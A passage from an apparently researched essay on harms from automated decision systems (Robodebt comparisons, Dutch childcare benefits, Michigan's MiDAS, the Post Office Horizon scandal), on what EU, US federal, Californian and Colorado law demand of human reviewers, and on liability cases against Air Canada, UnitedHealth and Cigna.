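About 69,000 people applied for redress, and the government has recognised more than 43,000 as victims. Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a February government statement, reports that each receives at least €30,000. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) puts the average after assessment at over €40,000, which implies a total of at least €1.7 billion. Parents who lost more, such as a home or a job, can claim further damages. By March 2026, about 19,000 had claimed them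 and 3,300 had received them. Another body that calculates actual losses had a queue of 9,000 parents, which would have taken 15 years to clear, so the government asked them to choose a faster procedure.

The courts are still deciding who counts as a victim. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children of an affected mother. She had faced more than €200,000 in demands and deductions, only some of them justified, and had already received €197,092. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* also reports that the court considered the family an exceptional case, so other children cannot automatically claim.

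The redress scheme also suffered an oversight failure. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, nearly half the total. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the findings, which are based on seven people closely involved in the assessments and on internal emails and memos. Senior officials and politicians had ignored repeated internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for genuine victims. The ministry will not ask for the money back. After the first scandal, turning away a genuine victim was the politically dangerous mistake, and officials seem to have avoided it as single-mindedly as they had once pursued overpayments.

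Palmen, whose memo went unheeded in 2017, is now the minister in charge of redress. Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that members of parliament complained in October 2026 that they saw no concrete action from her to speed up redress.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' records. Like Robodebt, it could spread earnings evenly over a longer period, in this case a quarter, making it look as if people had worked in weeks when they had not.

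When the records differed, the agency sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire about whether they had meant to mislead it. Often it went only to an online account that the person had stopped using after finding a job. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud, in most cases without an employee having looked at the evidence. The claimant then owed the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

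The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the period up to August 2015. It had made 40,195 of them without human involvement, and 85% of these were wrong. Employees had played some part in the other 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so the difference may partly reflect which cases they handled. Even if human involvement did halve the error rate, the agency still wrongly accused about 10,000 people of fraud in cases where employees played a part, in addition to about 34,000 in the fully automated cases.

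Lawyers for claimants noticed the pattern early because many of their clients had the same story. In April 2015, a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court. The agency ended fully automatic fraud findings that summer, less than two years after they began, and agreed in a 2017 settlement to review past cases. The state's auditor general did not criticise the system until 2016, after the automatic findings had ended.

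The agency refunded about $21 million. Claimants who wanted damages for lost homes, ruined credit or bankruptcy waited much longer, because the state argued that they had sued too late and that it could not owe damages for violating its own constitution. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in 2022, by four votes to three. The state then agreed to pay $20 million.

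The state moved the agency's director to another job in 2017. Claimants had sued several officials and the companies that helped build MiDAS. A federal appeals court let the case against the officials go ahead in 2019 but ruled for the remaining defendants in 2023.

### Horizon

In 1999, the state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built and run by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon recorded more money than a branch held, the subpostmaster, usually a self-employed shopkeeper, had to make up the difference. Many paid out of their savings. The Post Office dismissed others or prosecuted them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

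Subpostmasters could see the totals but not the data they needed to find out what had gone wrong. Fujitsu's engineers could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Helpline staff often told callers that nobody else was having problems. The subpostmasters were in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where people are blamed for the failures of a system they have little control over.

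The criminal courts did not protect the sub-postmasters. The Post Office conducted most of the prosecutions itself, so it decided whom to charge and which evidence to disclose, despite its strong interest in Horizon's reputation. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

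The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In 2013, independent investigators hired by the Post Office reported defects that had affected dozens of branches, and a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu expert had failed to tell courts about known bugs. The Post Office stopped using Horizon data to prosecute people but continued to defend the system in public, and in 2015 it ended the investigators' work. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, has since concluded that Post Office and Fujitsu managers "maintained a fiction" that the data was accurate, as City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports.

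A civil case by 555 subpostmasters finally defeated that fiction. In December 2019, twenty years after the Post Office introduced Horizon, the High Court ruled that bugs in the system could cause shortfalls and had done so. The Post Office settled for £58 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal costs. The Court of Appeal began to overturn convictions in large numbers in 2021, but most still stood in January 2024, when a television drama caused public outrage. Parliament then passed a law quashing convictions.

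About 1,000 people had been convicted, and some 236 had gone to prison. In the first volume of his report, published in July 2025, Williams found about 10,000 people eligible for compensation and considered it a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. That volume covered the harm and the compensation, and left the question of blame for later.

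By 31 January 2026, Post Office claimants had received about £1.44 billion, but 2,434 people were still waiting for full redress, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026). Fujitsu accepts a "moral obligation" to contribute to the bill of about £2 billion, but when the article was written it had paid nothing and was still earning money from public contracts.

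Nobody has yet stood trial for what the Post Office and Fujitsu did. Police have 53 people of interest and have interviewed 13 under caution, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. Detectives aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but say this could slip by as much as five years unless their team of 111 nearly doubles. They need up to £19.3 million for the year and had received a £2.8 million grant. In the best-known personal penalty so far, Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, lost the honour she had received for her services to it.

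### Comparing the four

| Case | Years until stopped | Body that stopped it | Compensation | Personal consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Over 4 (2015–2019) | The government, when it was about to lose in the Federal Court | A$587 million in two settlements, plus refunds | NACC found two officials seriously corrupt but did not refer them for prosecution |
| Dutch childcare benefits | About 13 for the repayment rule (2006–2019), 7 for the risk model (2013–2020) | The Council of State, under pressure from parliament and the press | At least €30,000 each for over 43,000 parents | Cabinet resigned; no prosecutions |
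| MiDAS | Just under 2 (2013–2015) | The agency, after claimants sued in federal court | $20 million, plus about $21 million in refunds | Director moved to another job |
| Horizon | About 14 for prosecutions (1999–2013), 20 until the Post Office lost in court | The High Court | £1.44 billion by January 2026 | Former chief executive lost an honour; police investigating 53 people |

In each case, somebody knew the system was producing wrong results well before it stopped, but the information did not reach anyone with both the power to stop it and a reason to. The tribunal members who cancelled Robodebts could decide only the case in front of them. The Ombudsman could look at the whole scheme but depended on the department for documents. The people who could have acted on these warnings had usually promised the savings or defended the system in public. In its response to the Royal Commission,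 the Australian Government accepted that institutional checks should have stopped Robodebt long before a court did.

Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations would make warnings less likely to be missed. Officials would have to attach legal advice to Cabinet proposals, departments would be required by law to help the Ombudsman, and the tribunal would publish first-level decisions that raise important legal points. These changes are inexpensive and would help however complicated the software is. They would not have been enough in the Netherlands, where the highest court heard parents' arguments for years and rejected them.

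Having a person review each case would have given only limited protection. Under Robodebt, an experienced compliance officer could have cleared many people by phoning their employers. But the Dutch officials who did check files were applying the all-or-nothing rule as the courts then understood it. A careful reviewer will apply an unjust rule accurately, and only someone with authority over the rule can correct it.

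The compensation is large in three of the four cases, but taxpayers have paid nearly all of it. It usually comes years after the officials responsible have changed jobs or retired, so the prospect of it probably has little influence on their decisions. Findings of fault did not reliably lead to personal penalties either. The NACC could compel people to speak but could not punish them. Dutch voters could have removed Rutte and chose not to. The British police may still bring charges, but they hope to send files to prosecutors nearly thirty years after Horizon was introduced.

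The Michigan case may have moved quickly because the claimants acted together. They had a union and specialist lawyers behind them, and after 18 months they challenged the whole procedure in court instead of appealing one fraud finding at a time. The British subpostmasters also won by joining together, but by then many had spent a decade believing they were alone. This explanation is plausible, but four cases that differ in so many other ways are too few to establish it.

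These cases are also famous because oversight failed, so they cannot show how often it works. When an agency withdraws a faulty system after losing its first few appeals, there is no royal commission and usually no newspaper story. The cases also cannot show which weaknesses matter most, because agencies that corrected their mistakes quickly may also have had unpublished tribunal decisions and managers who disliked bad news. To find out, researchers would have to list the systems that governments introduced over some period, before knowing how they turned out, and follow all of them.

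## What does the law demand of the human reviewer?

MiDAS made most of its fraud findings without anyone looking at the evidence, and many laws on automated decisions aim to prevent that. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement. Others require institutions to have a trained person oversee the model, or let people ask for someone to reconsider a decision that went against them. Having an official approve a model's recommendations can bring an institution under one law and exempt it from another.

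### Decisions made "solely" by a machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by legislation that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the outcome.

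The official who hears such an objection has a clear job, but Article 22 does not specify what an official must do for a decision to stop being "solely" automated. Guidance from European data protection authorities fills part of this gap. It requires that the official have the authority and competence to change the decision, and it bars institutions from escaping the article by fabricating human involvement. A forum that sees only the file will still struggle to tell whether the official considered the decision or approved it by reflex.

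The EU Court of Justice partly avoided this difficulty in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay debts. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for details. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that computing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges worried that applicants would otherwise get no explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe them one and the lender would not know how the score was computed.

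Under the ruling, the score's effect on the applicant matters more than the reviewer's diligence. A bank clerk may do nothing wrong by following an accurate score, but the credit agency that computed it still has to comply with Article 22. But the court did not define "strongly". A score that leads to refusal almost every time clearly qualifies. The benefits agency's reviewers reject one flag in ten, so a court could decide their case either way.

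### The AI Act's duties

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including recruitment, credit scoring, some police work, and decisions to grant or reclaim public benefits. Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column shows how these apply to the benefits agency.

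| What the reviewer must be able to do | What this could mean at the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Reviewers know that a fifth of flags are wrong, and in which kinds of claim |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training shows reviewers wrong flags that looked convincing |
| Interpret the output correctly | Reviewers know whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of overpayment or only a high rank |
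| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Rejecting a flag takes no more effort than approving it |
| Interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar | Someone can hold back the letters when a batch looks wrong |

These provisions concern what reviewers are able to do, not what they actually do. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities.

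Article 26 requires the institution that uses the system to follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the institution controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents, keep the system's logs for at least six months and cooperate with regulators. Employers must inform their workers before using such a system on them, and anyone who uses an Annex III system to help make decisions about people must tell those people. Public authorities must register their use of such systems.

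A reviewer with four minutes per file could argue that the "necessary support" includes enough time to read it, though the Act sets no minimum. A regulator could also question the manager about the duties to monitor and keep logs. But neither article requires an institution to show that its reviewers catch errors. Green wanted that evidence before adoption, and awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute for it.

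Neither article imposes duties on the reviewer personally, so the Act gives little basis for making that person a scapegoat. An institution that breaches Article 26 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined, so a benefits agency may face no fine.

### The delay to December 2027

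These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force a few days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

EU legislators justified the delay by saying that national authorities were not ready and neither were the harmonised standards, the technical documents that let a vendor show it complies. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, had come out that month and that the others were still in development. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates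 are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. Vendors may therefore still have to comply before the remaining standards exist.

A system already in use when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities must make their existing systems comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that introduces its model in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Articles 14 and 26 apply to it.

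### Classification by purpose

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, an institution cannot avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that its model only advises and a person decides. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises the reasoning, a human reviewer does not affect the classification because the reviewer does not change the purpose for which a vendor intends its system. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would make little sense for that oversight to remove a system from the high-risk class.

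Under the draft, a vendor that promotes high-risk uses in its marketing cannot disclaim them in its terms of service.

The Commission extended its consultation on the draft guidelines to 23 July 2026 and has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). Even then the guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

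Article 6(3) of the Act exempts an Annex III system from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. A vendor that relies on it must still register the system in an EU database, so outsiders can at least find out which systems vendors have exempted. The law firm Cooley reports that the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Parliament and the Council refused.

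### Homeland Security's exemptions

In the United States, human review can help take a federal AI system out of the strictest category. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, governs how federal agencies use AI. It classes a use as high-impact when the output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on matters such as civil rights, employment, government services or safety. Agencies must test high-impact systems before deployment, assess and monitor their effects, train staff, provide fail-safes and offer people an appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

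The memorandum presumes that certain uses, including many in law enforcement and hiring, are high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption by documenting that a particular use does not meet the definition. A footnote confirms that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has often used this option. In January 2026 it listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, its reason was that the AI played a supporting role. Just Security describes DHS using human review in the same way before M-25-21, under rules that called such systems "rights-impacting".

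One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to extract addresses from documents such as warrants. DHS says it is exempt because its outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions about individuals. Another exempted system, a set of surveillance towers on the border, detects moving objects, estimates whether they are likely to be people and alerts agents. DHS says the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item".

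Emily Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls this reasoning a fallacy in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026). She argues that people cannot unsee an output, so whatever they do next rests partly on it. As a general argument this is too broad, because it would make every tool that anyone consults high-impact and leave the word "principal" with no function. Her criticism of the towers is stronger. Agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. An agent who arrives can correct a false alarm, but nobody reviews the people the system did not flag or the decision to send agents to one place instead of another.

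ELITE is a harder case. DHS's reasoning is sound if officers always check the extracted address against the warrant, which they can do in seconds, but if they skip the check, a misread address could send them to the wrong home. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) also lists "higher-quality leads" as an expected benefit, which suggests that the addresses affect what officers do next.

EU law would not settle the matter automatically. The AI Act's recitals give turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and DHS describes ELITE as doing that. But the Commission's draft treats connected systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Froude writes that ICE agents use the app to map potential deportation targets. If the extracted addresses feed that map, a European regulator would have to classify the extraction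 and the mapping together.

The larger problem with the American approach is that an agency claiming its staff review every output is exempt from the memorandum's rules on training, monitoring and appeals, although these rules would make the review effective. It may also disclose less. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes how Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity tool for travellers as not high-impact by July, gave no reason and erased what it had published about managing the tool's risks. DHS did explain its downgrade of a visa database, which it called an advanced search function, and it moved one airport screening tool into the high-impact class.

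### A stricter interpretation for hiring

The federal Office of Personnel Management has since interpreted the same definition more carefully. Its director, Scott Kupor, wants agencies to use more AI, but *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) states that human oversight alone does not exempt a system. The exemption depends on whether the official's own judgement or the AI's output supplied the justification for the decision.

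Suppose a model summarises applications and suggests who lacks the minimum qualifications. In Kupor's view, the system is generally not high-impact if an official examines the whole application, would reach the same result from the original documents and cites those documents in the reasons. If officials simply approve the suggestions, or restate the model's rationale as their own, the agency must treat the system as high-impact. Agencies should also check samples for accuracy, especially for rejected applicants.

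This test is sensible, but meeting it uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save. An official who reads 300 complete applications at ten minutes each needs 50 hours, with or without summaries. Officials will be tempted to claim the exemption and skip the reading. Recorded reasons offer limited protection against this, as in the Loomis case. The agency also makes the determination itself and reports it to its own chief AI officer, so no outside forum has to agree. The guidance covers only hiring and gives applicants no rights they could enforce in court.

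### California's rule on corroboration

California's SB 947, which became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027, covers a narrower set of decisions. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the law's text. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses.

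The employer may not use output that it cannot corroborate or that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The reviewer therefore has a veto, and a failure to find supporting evidence counts in the employee's favour. Under Robodebt, by contrast, people had to disprove the computer's figure.

A reviewer can end up checking an output against the same faulty data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse's tracking software reports that a packer was idle for 40 minutes, when her scanner had actually broken. The reviewer opens the scanner log, sees a 40-minute gap and confirms the report. The law seems to allow this, because the log is the data behind the output. Checking how many parcels she packed or asking her supervisor would reveal the mistake, but the employer can choose which evidence to use. The law also doesn't require the reviewer to have any training.

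The law also does not define "primarily." Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* noted the same problem in SB 7, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2025. That bill did not show where relying primarily on a system becomes relying solely on it. Under SB 947, the line between relying primarily on the output and treating it as one factor among several matters more, because an employer that treats it as one factor does not have to corroborate it or give notice.

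In a case about the review requirement, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This protection is valuable because the employer holds the records. But the employee first has to find out that there was a system, and an employer that denies relying primarily on one need not send the notice disclosing it. Earlier versions of the bill let workers sue for damages themselves, but the final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

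California has stricter rules about who reviews health insurance decisions. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer may not let AI refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or other professional competent in the relevant field must make that decision after considering the patient's own history. The licence requirement ensures that the reviewer is trained, but not that the insurer gives them enough time.

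### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. It would have required institutions and vendors to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and the new law applies from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the main change is that the law no longer imposes duties of care or requires risk assessments and notices to the attorney general. The new law instead requires that the people affected be informed.

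The new law covers decisions on education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, including by scoring or ranking people. This is a much lower threshold than "solely" or "primarily", so adding a human reviewer will rarely take a decision outside the law.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires institutions to give notice that they use such a system, though a prominent public notice is enough. They must explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. The person affected can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision. Institutions and vendors must keep records for three years, and vendors must provide instructions for monitoring and human review.

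The law defines "meaningful human review" in more detail than most laws do. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and may not default to the system's output. They must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limits, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. These requirements would disqualify a benefits reviewer who sees only the model's summary.

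However, institutions have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An institution that receives thousands of requests could argue that reading every file would cost too much, but that is when people most need the review. The attorney general must issue rules on the subject by January 2027 and could narrow this exception. The law also excludes activities related to fraud prevention, so a system like MiDAS might not be covered at all.

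The two camps had negotiated for years. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) reports that opponents of the 2024 act expected it to impose heavy costs on companies, and that many in the technology industry thought companies would avoid doing business in the state. Supporters of stricter rules wanted more protection for consumers. The industry had some reason to complain about the 2024 act, since an open-ended duty of care makes it hard for a small employer to know when it has done enough. Requirements to give notices and keep records are easier to comply with and easier for the attorney general to check.

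The strongest reason for the old duties is that individuals cannot see patterns across decisions. A rejected applicant may learn that a model scored her, but not that it generally scores women lower. Review on request also corrects only the cases of people who ask. The old act would have made institutions look for these patterns. The new act leaves that search to the attorney general, who must normally give an institution 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. Individuals cannot sue under the new act.

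### What is the person for?

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn legislators against putting a person into a process without deciding what that person should do. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Adding a human to a model creates new weaknesses, such as automation bias, even though the lists suggest it will combine the strengths of both. The three law professors disagree sharply with one another about whether people or algorithms make better decisions, so their warning does not depend on a preference for either.

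"Humans in the Loop" (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles. A person may be there to correct errors, to keep a system working in an emergency, to justify its decisions, to protect the dignity of those affected, to take responsibility, to slow the process down, to help users deal with the system, to keep a job in human hands, or merely to show that somebody was involved. These roles can conflict. For example, an official who has to hear every claimant out has less time to review the large number of cases needed to find patterns of error.

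| Law or policy | What the person is for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Hearing an objection | What the person who approved the original decision had to do |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Reducing risks to health, safety and rights | How many errors reviewers should catch |
| M-25-21, as Kupor interprets it for hiring | Supplying the justification for the decision | Who outside the agency checks that they did |
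| California's SB 947 | Confirming the grounds for discipline or dismissal | How independent the evidence must be |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Reconsidering a decision on request | When a review costs too much to offer |

Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate. The final Act is better because legislators added a duty to assign oversight to competent people with authority and support. But it still gives every reviewer the same general aim, whether they work in a bank or at a border. SB 947 gives the reviewer the most precise task, but covers only discipline and dismissal. Colorado's law describes a good reviewer best, but its duty to provide one is the weakest.

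A defined role also does little for people whose cases never reach the reviewer. Suppose an employer's model ranks 200 job applicants and a manager carefully reads the top 20 applications. The manager may choose well among those 20, but the ranking alone decided the outcome for the other 180. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, Article 22 might well apply to those 180. The AI Act will treat the system as high-risk, and in Colorado the rejected applicants could ask for a review. SB 947 would not help them because it does not cover hiring.

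Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the person and the machine as one system and cite railways and nuclear reactors as industries where regulators have done this better. US nuclear regulators license reactor operators individually and limit their daily and weekly working hours. None of the five laws and policies in the table limits how many files a reviewer may handle.

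## Who can be made to pay for a harmful joint decision?

When a regulator fines an institution for breaching the AI Act, the people the institution harmed receive none of the money. To get compensation, they usually have to sue the reviewer, the institution, the vendor or, if a public body made the decision, the state.

### The reviewer

The usual claim against an individual is negligence. The injured person must show that the reviewer owed them a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person in that job would have been, and so caused the damage. A doctor clearly owes a duty to a patient, but a benefits official may owe none to a claimant. In the 1980s, the English Court of Appeal held in *Jones v Department of Employment* that an officer who had wrongly refused a man unemployment benefit owed him no duty of care, partly because the man could appeal. Judges generally cannot be sued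 over their rulings.

Even a reviewer who owes a duty of care is not negligent for missing a letter that no careful person could have found in four minutes. A reviewer who approved the file without reading it has a weaker defence, but probably could not pay much in damages.

Claimants therefore tend to sue the employer. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. But an employee must have committed a wrong. If the time limit made careful work impossible, the claimant has to argue that the institution was negligent in setting it, which requires evidence about workloads and error rates that the institution holds.

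### The institution

An institution cannot escape liability by blaming its software. In 2024, Air Canada went before a tribunal in British Columbia because its chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after booking. As Montgomery (2026) recounts in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal disagreed and ordered Air Canada to compensate the passenger. The sum was only about C$650, and small-claims tribunals do not bind other courts, but it is hard to imagine a higher court deciding otherwise. If the airline's argument had succeeded, the passenger would have had nobody to sue, because a chatbot has no money and no legal personality.

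Institutions more often say that a person made the decision. Two American health insurers are now defending that claim in court, and most of the public information about each case is still allegation.

The first case concerns nH Predict, a tool that compares patients with similar patients to estimate how much care they will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth uses it in its Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to fire employees who deviated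 from its estimates. UnitedHealth told reporters in 2023 that the tool is a guide and "is not used to make coverage determinations", according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025).

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had told customers in its documents that its clinical staff and physicians make decisions about their care. A court can decide, without regulating Medicare, whether the company kept that promise. The case is therefore narrower than its publicity suggests, because the accuracy of nH Predict won't by itself decide the outcome. An insurer could also protect itself from similar claims by not promising that clinicians make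 these decisions.

Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's four-stage appeals process. They alleged that UnitedHealth answered successful appeals with new denials and paid the few claims that got near the end, so no case ever became ready for a court. At that point in the lawsuit, he had to assume these allegations were true.

The "90% error rate" often attributed to nH Predict comes from the complaint's claim that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that, according to the plaintiffs, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those 18 patients had probably been wronged, but the appeals provide very little evidence about the other 9,980, who may have had weaker cases or been too ill to appeal.

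A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs nH Predict. The rise could mean that UnitedHealth wrongly cut off many patients or that it had previously paid for unnecessary care. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, the news site STAT reported internal documents in which managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. If that is accurate, clinicians had little room to disagree with the tool, whoever formally made the decision.

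In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' judgement, what savings it expected from buying naviHealth, how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI Review Board did. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) lets the company withhold the tool's source code, data and rules because the magistrate found them irrelevant to a contract dispute, not because they were trade secrets. The plaintiffs may therefore establish who made the decisions without learning how the model works.

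UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) calls the central allegation false and says nobody had testified about the facts by August 2026. On 1 September the magistrate let UnitedHealth add the defence that courts may not second-guess rates a regulator has approved, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The same order gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. No court has found that nH Predict wrongly denied anyone care.

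### Pushing the button

The second case concerns Cigna's PxDx, which checks whether a treatment matches the patient's diagnosis. The plaintiffs, relying on an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, allege that Cigna's doctors used it to reject over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That amounts to about 100 hours of review in total, compared with about 20,000 hours if the doctors had spent four minutes on each request.

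Cigna's plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The company argued that it had complied because its doctors used the PxDx algorithm to make the denials. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in March 2025. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that Cigna could not read its plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

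This is one of the clearest judicial statements that a signature does not amount to a human decision. But Drozd was interpreting the plans and assuming that the allegations were true, so Cigna can still show that its doctors did more than push a button. In its formal answer to the complaint (2025), Cigna denies that PxDx is an algorithm. It has also said that PxDx reviews claims only after treatment and that most patients pay nothing extra when it rejects one, Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

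Three of the six plaintiffs lost their challenge to PxDx because they could not show that it had handled their claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a special letter after every PxDx denial and had sent none to these three. They suspected that Cigna often conceals its use of PxDx but had no evidence to contradict the statement. Drozd also dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, leaving their challenge to how Cigna makes its decisions.

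Cigna has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its employees have begun to testify, according to Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation* (2026), a filing by lawyers for both sides. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. The court had scheduled a trial for November 2027, more than four years after the case began.

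### The vendor

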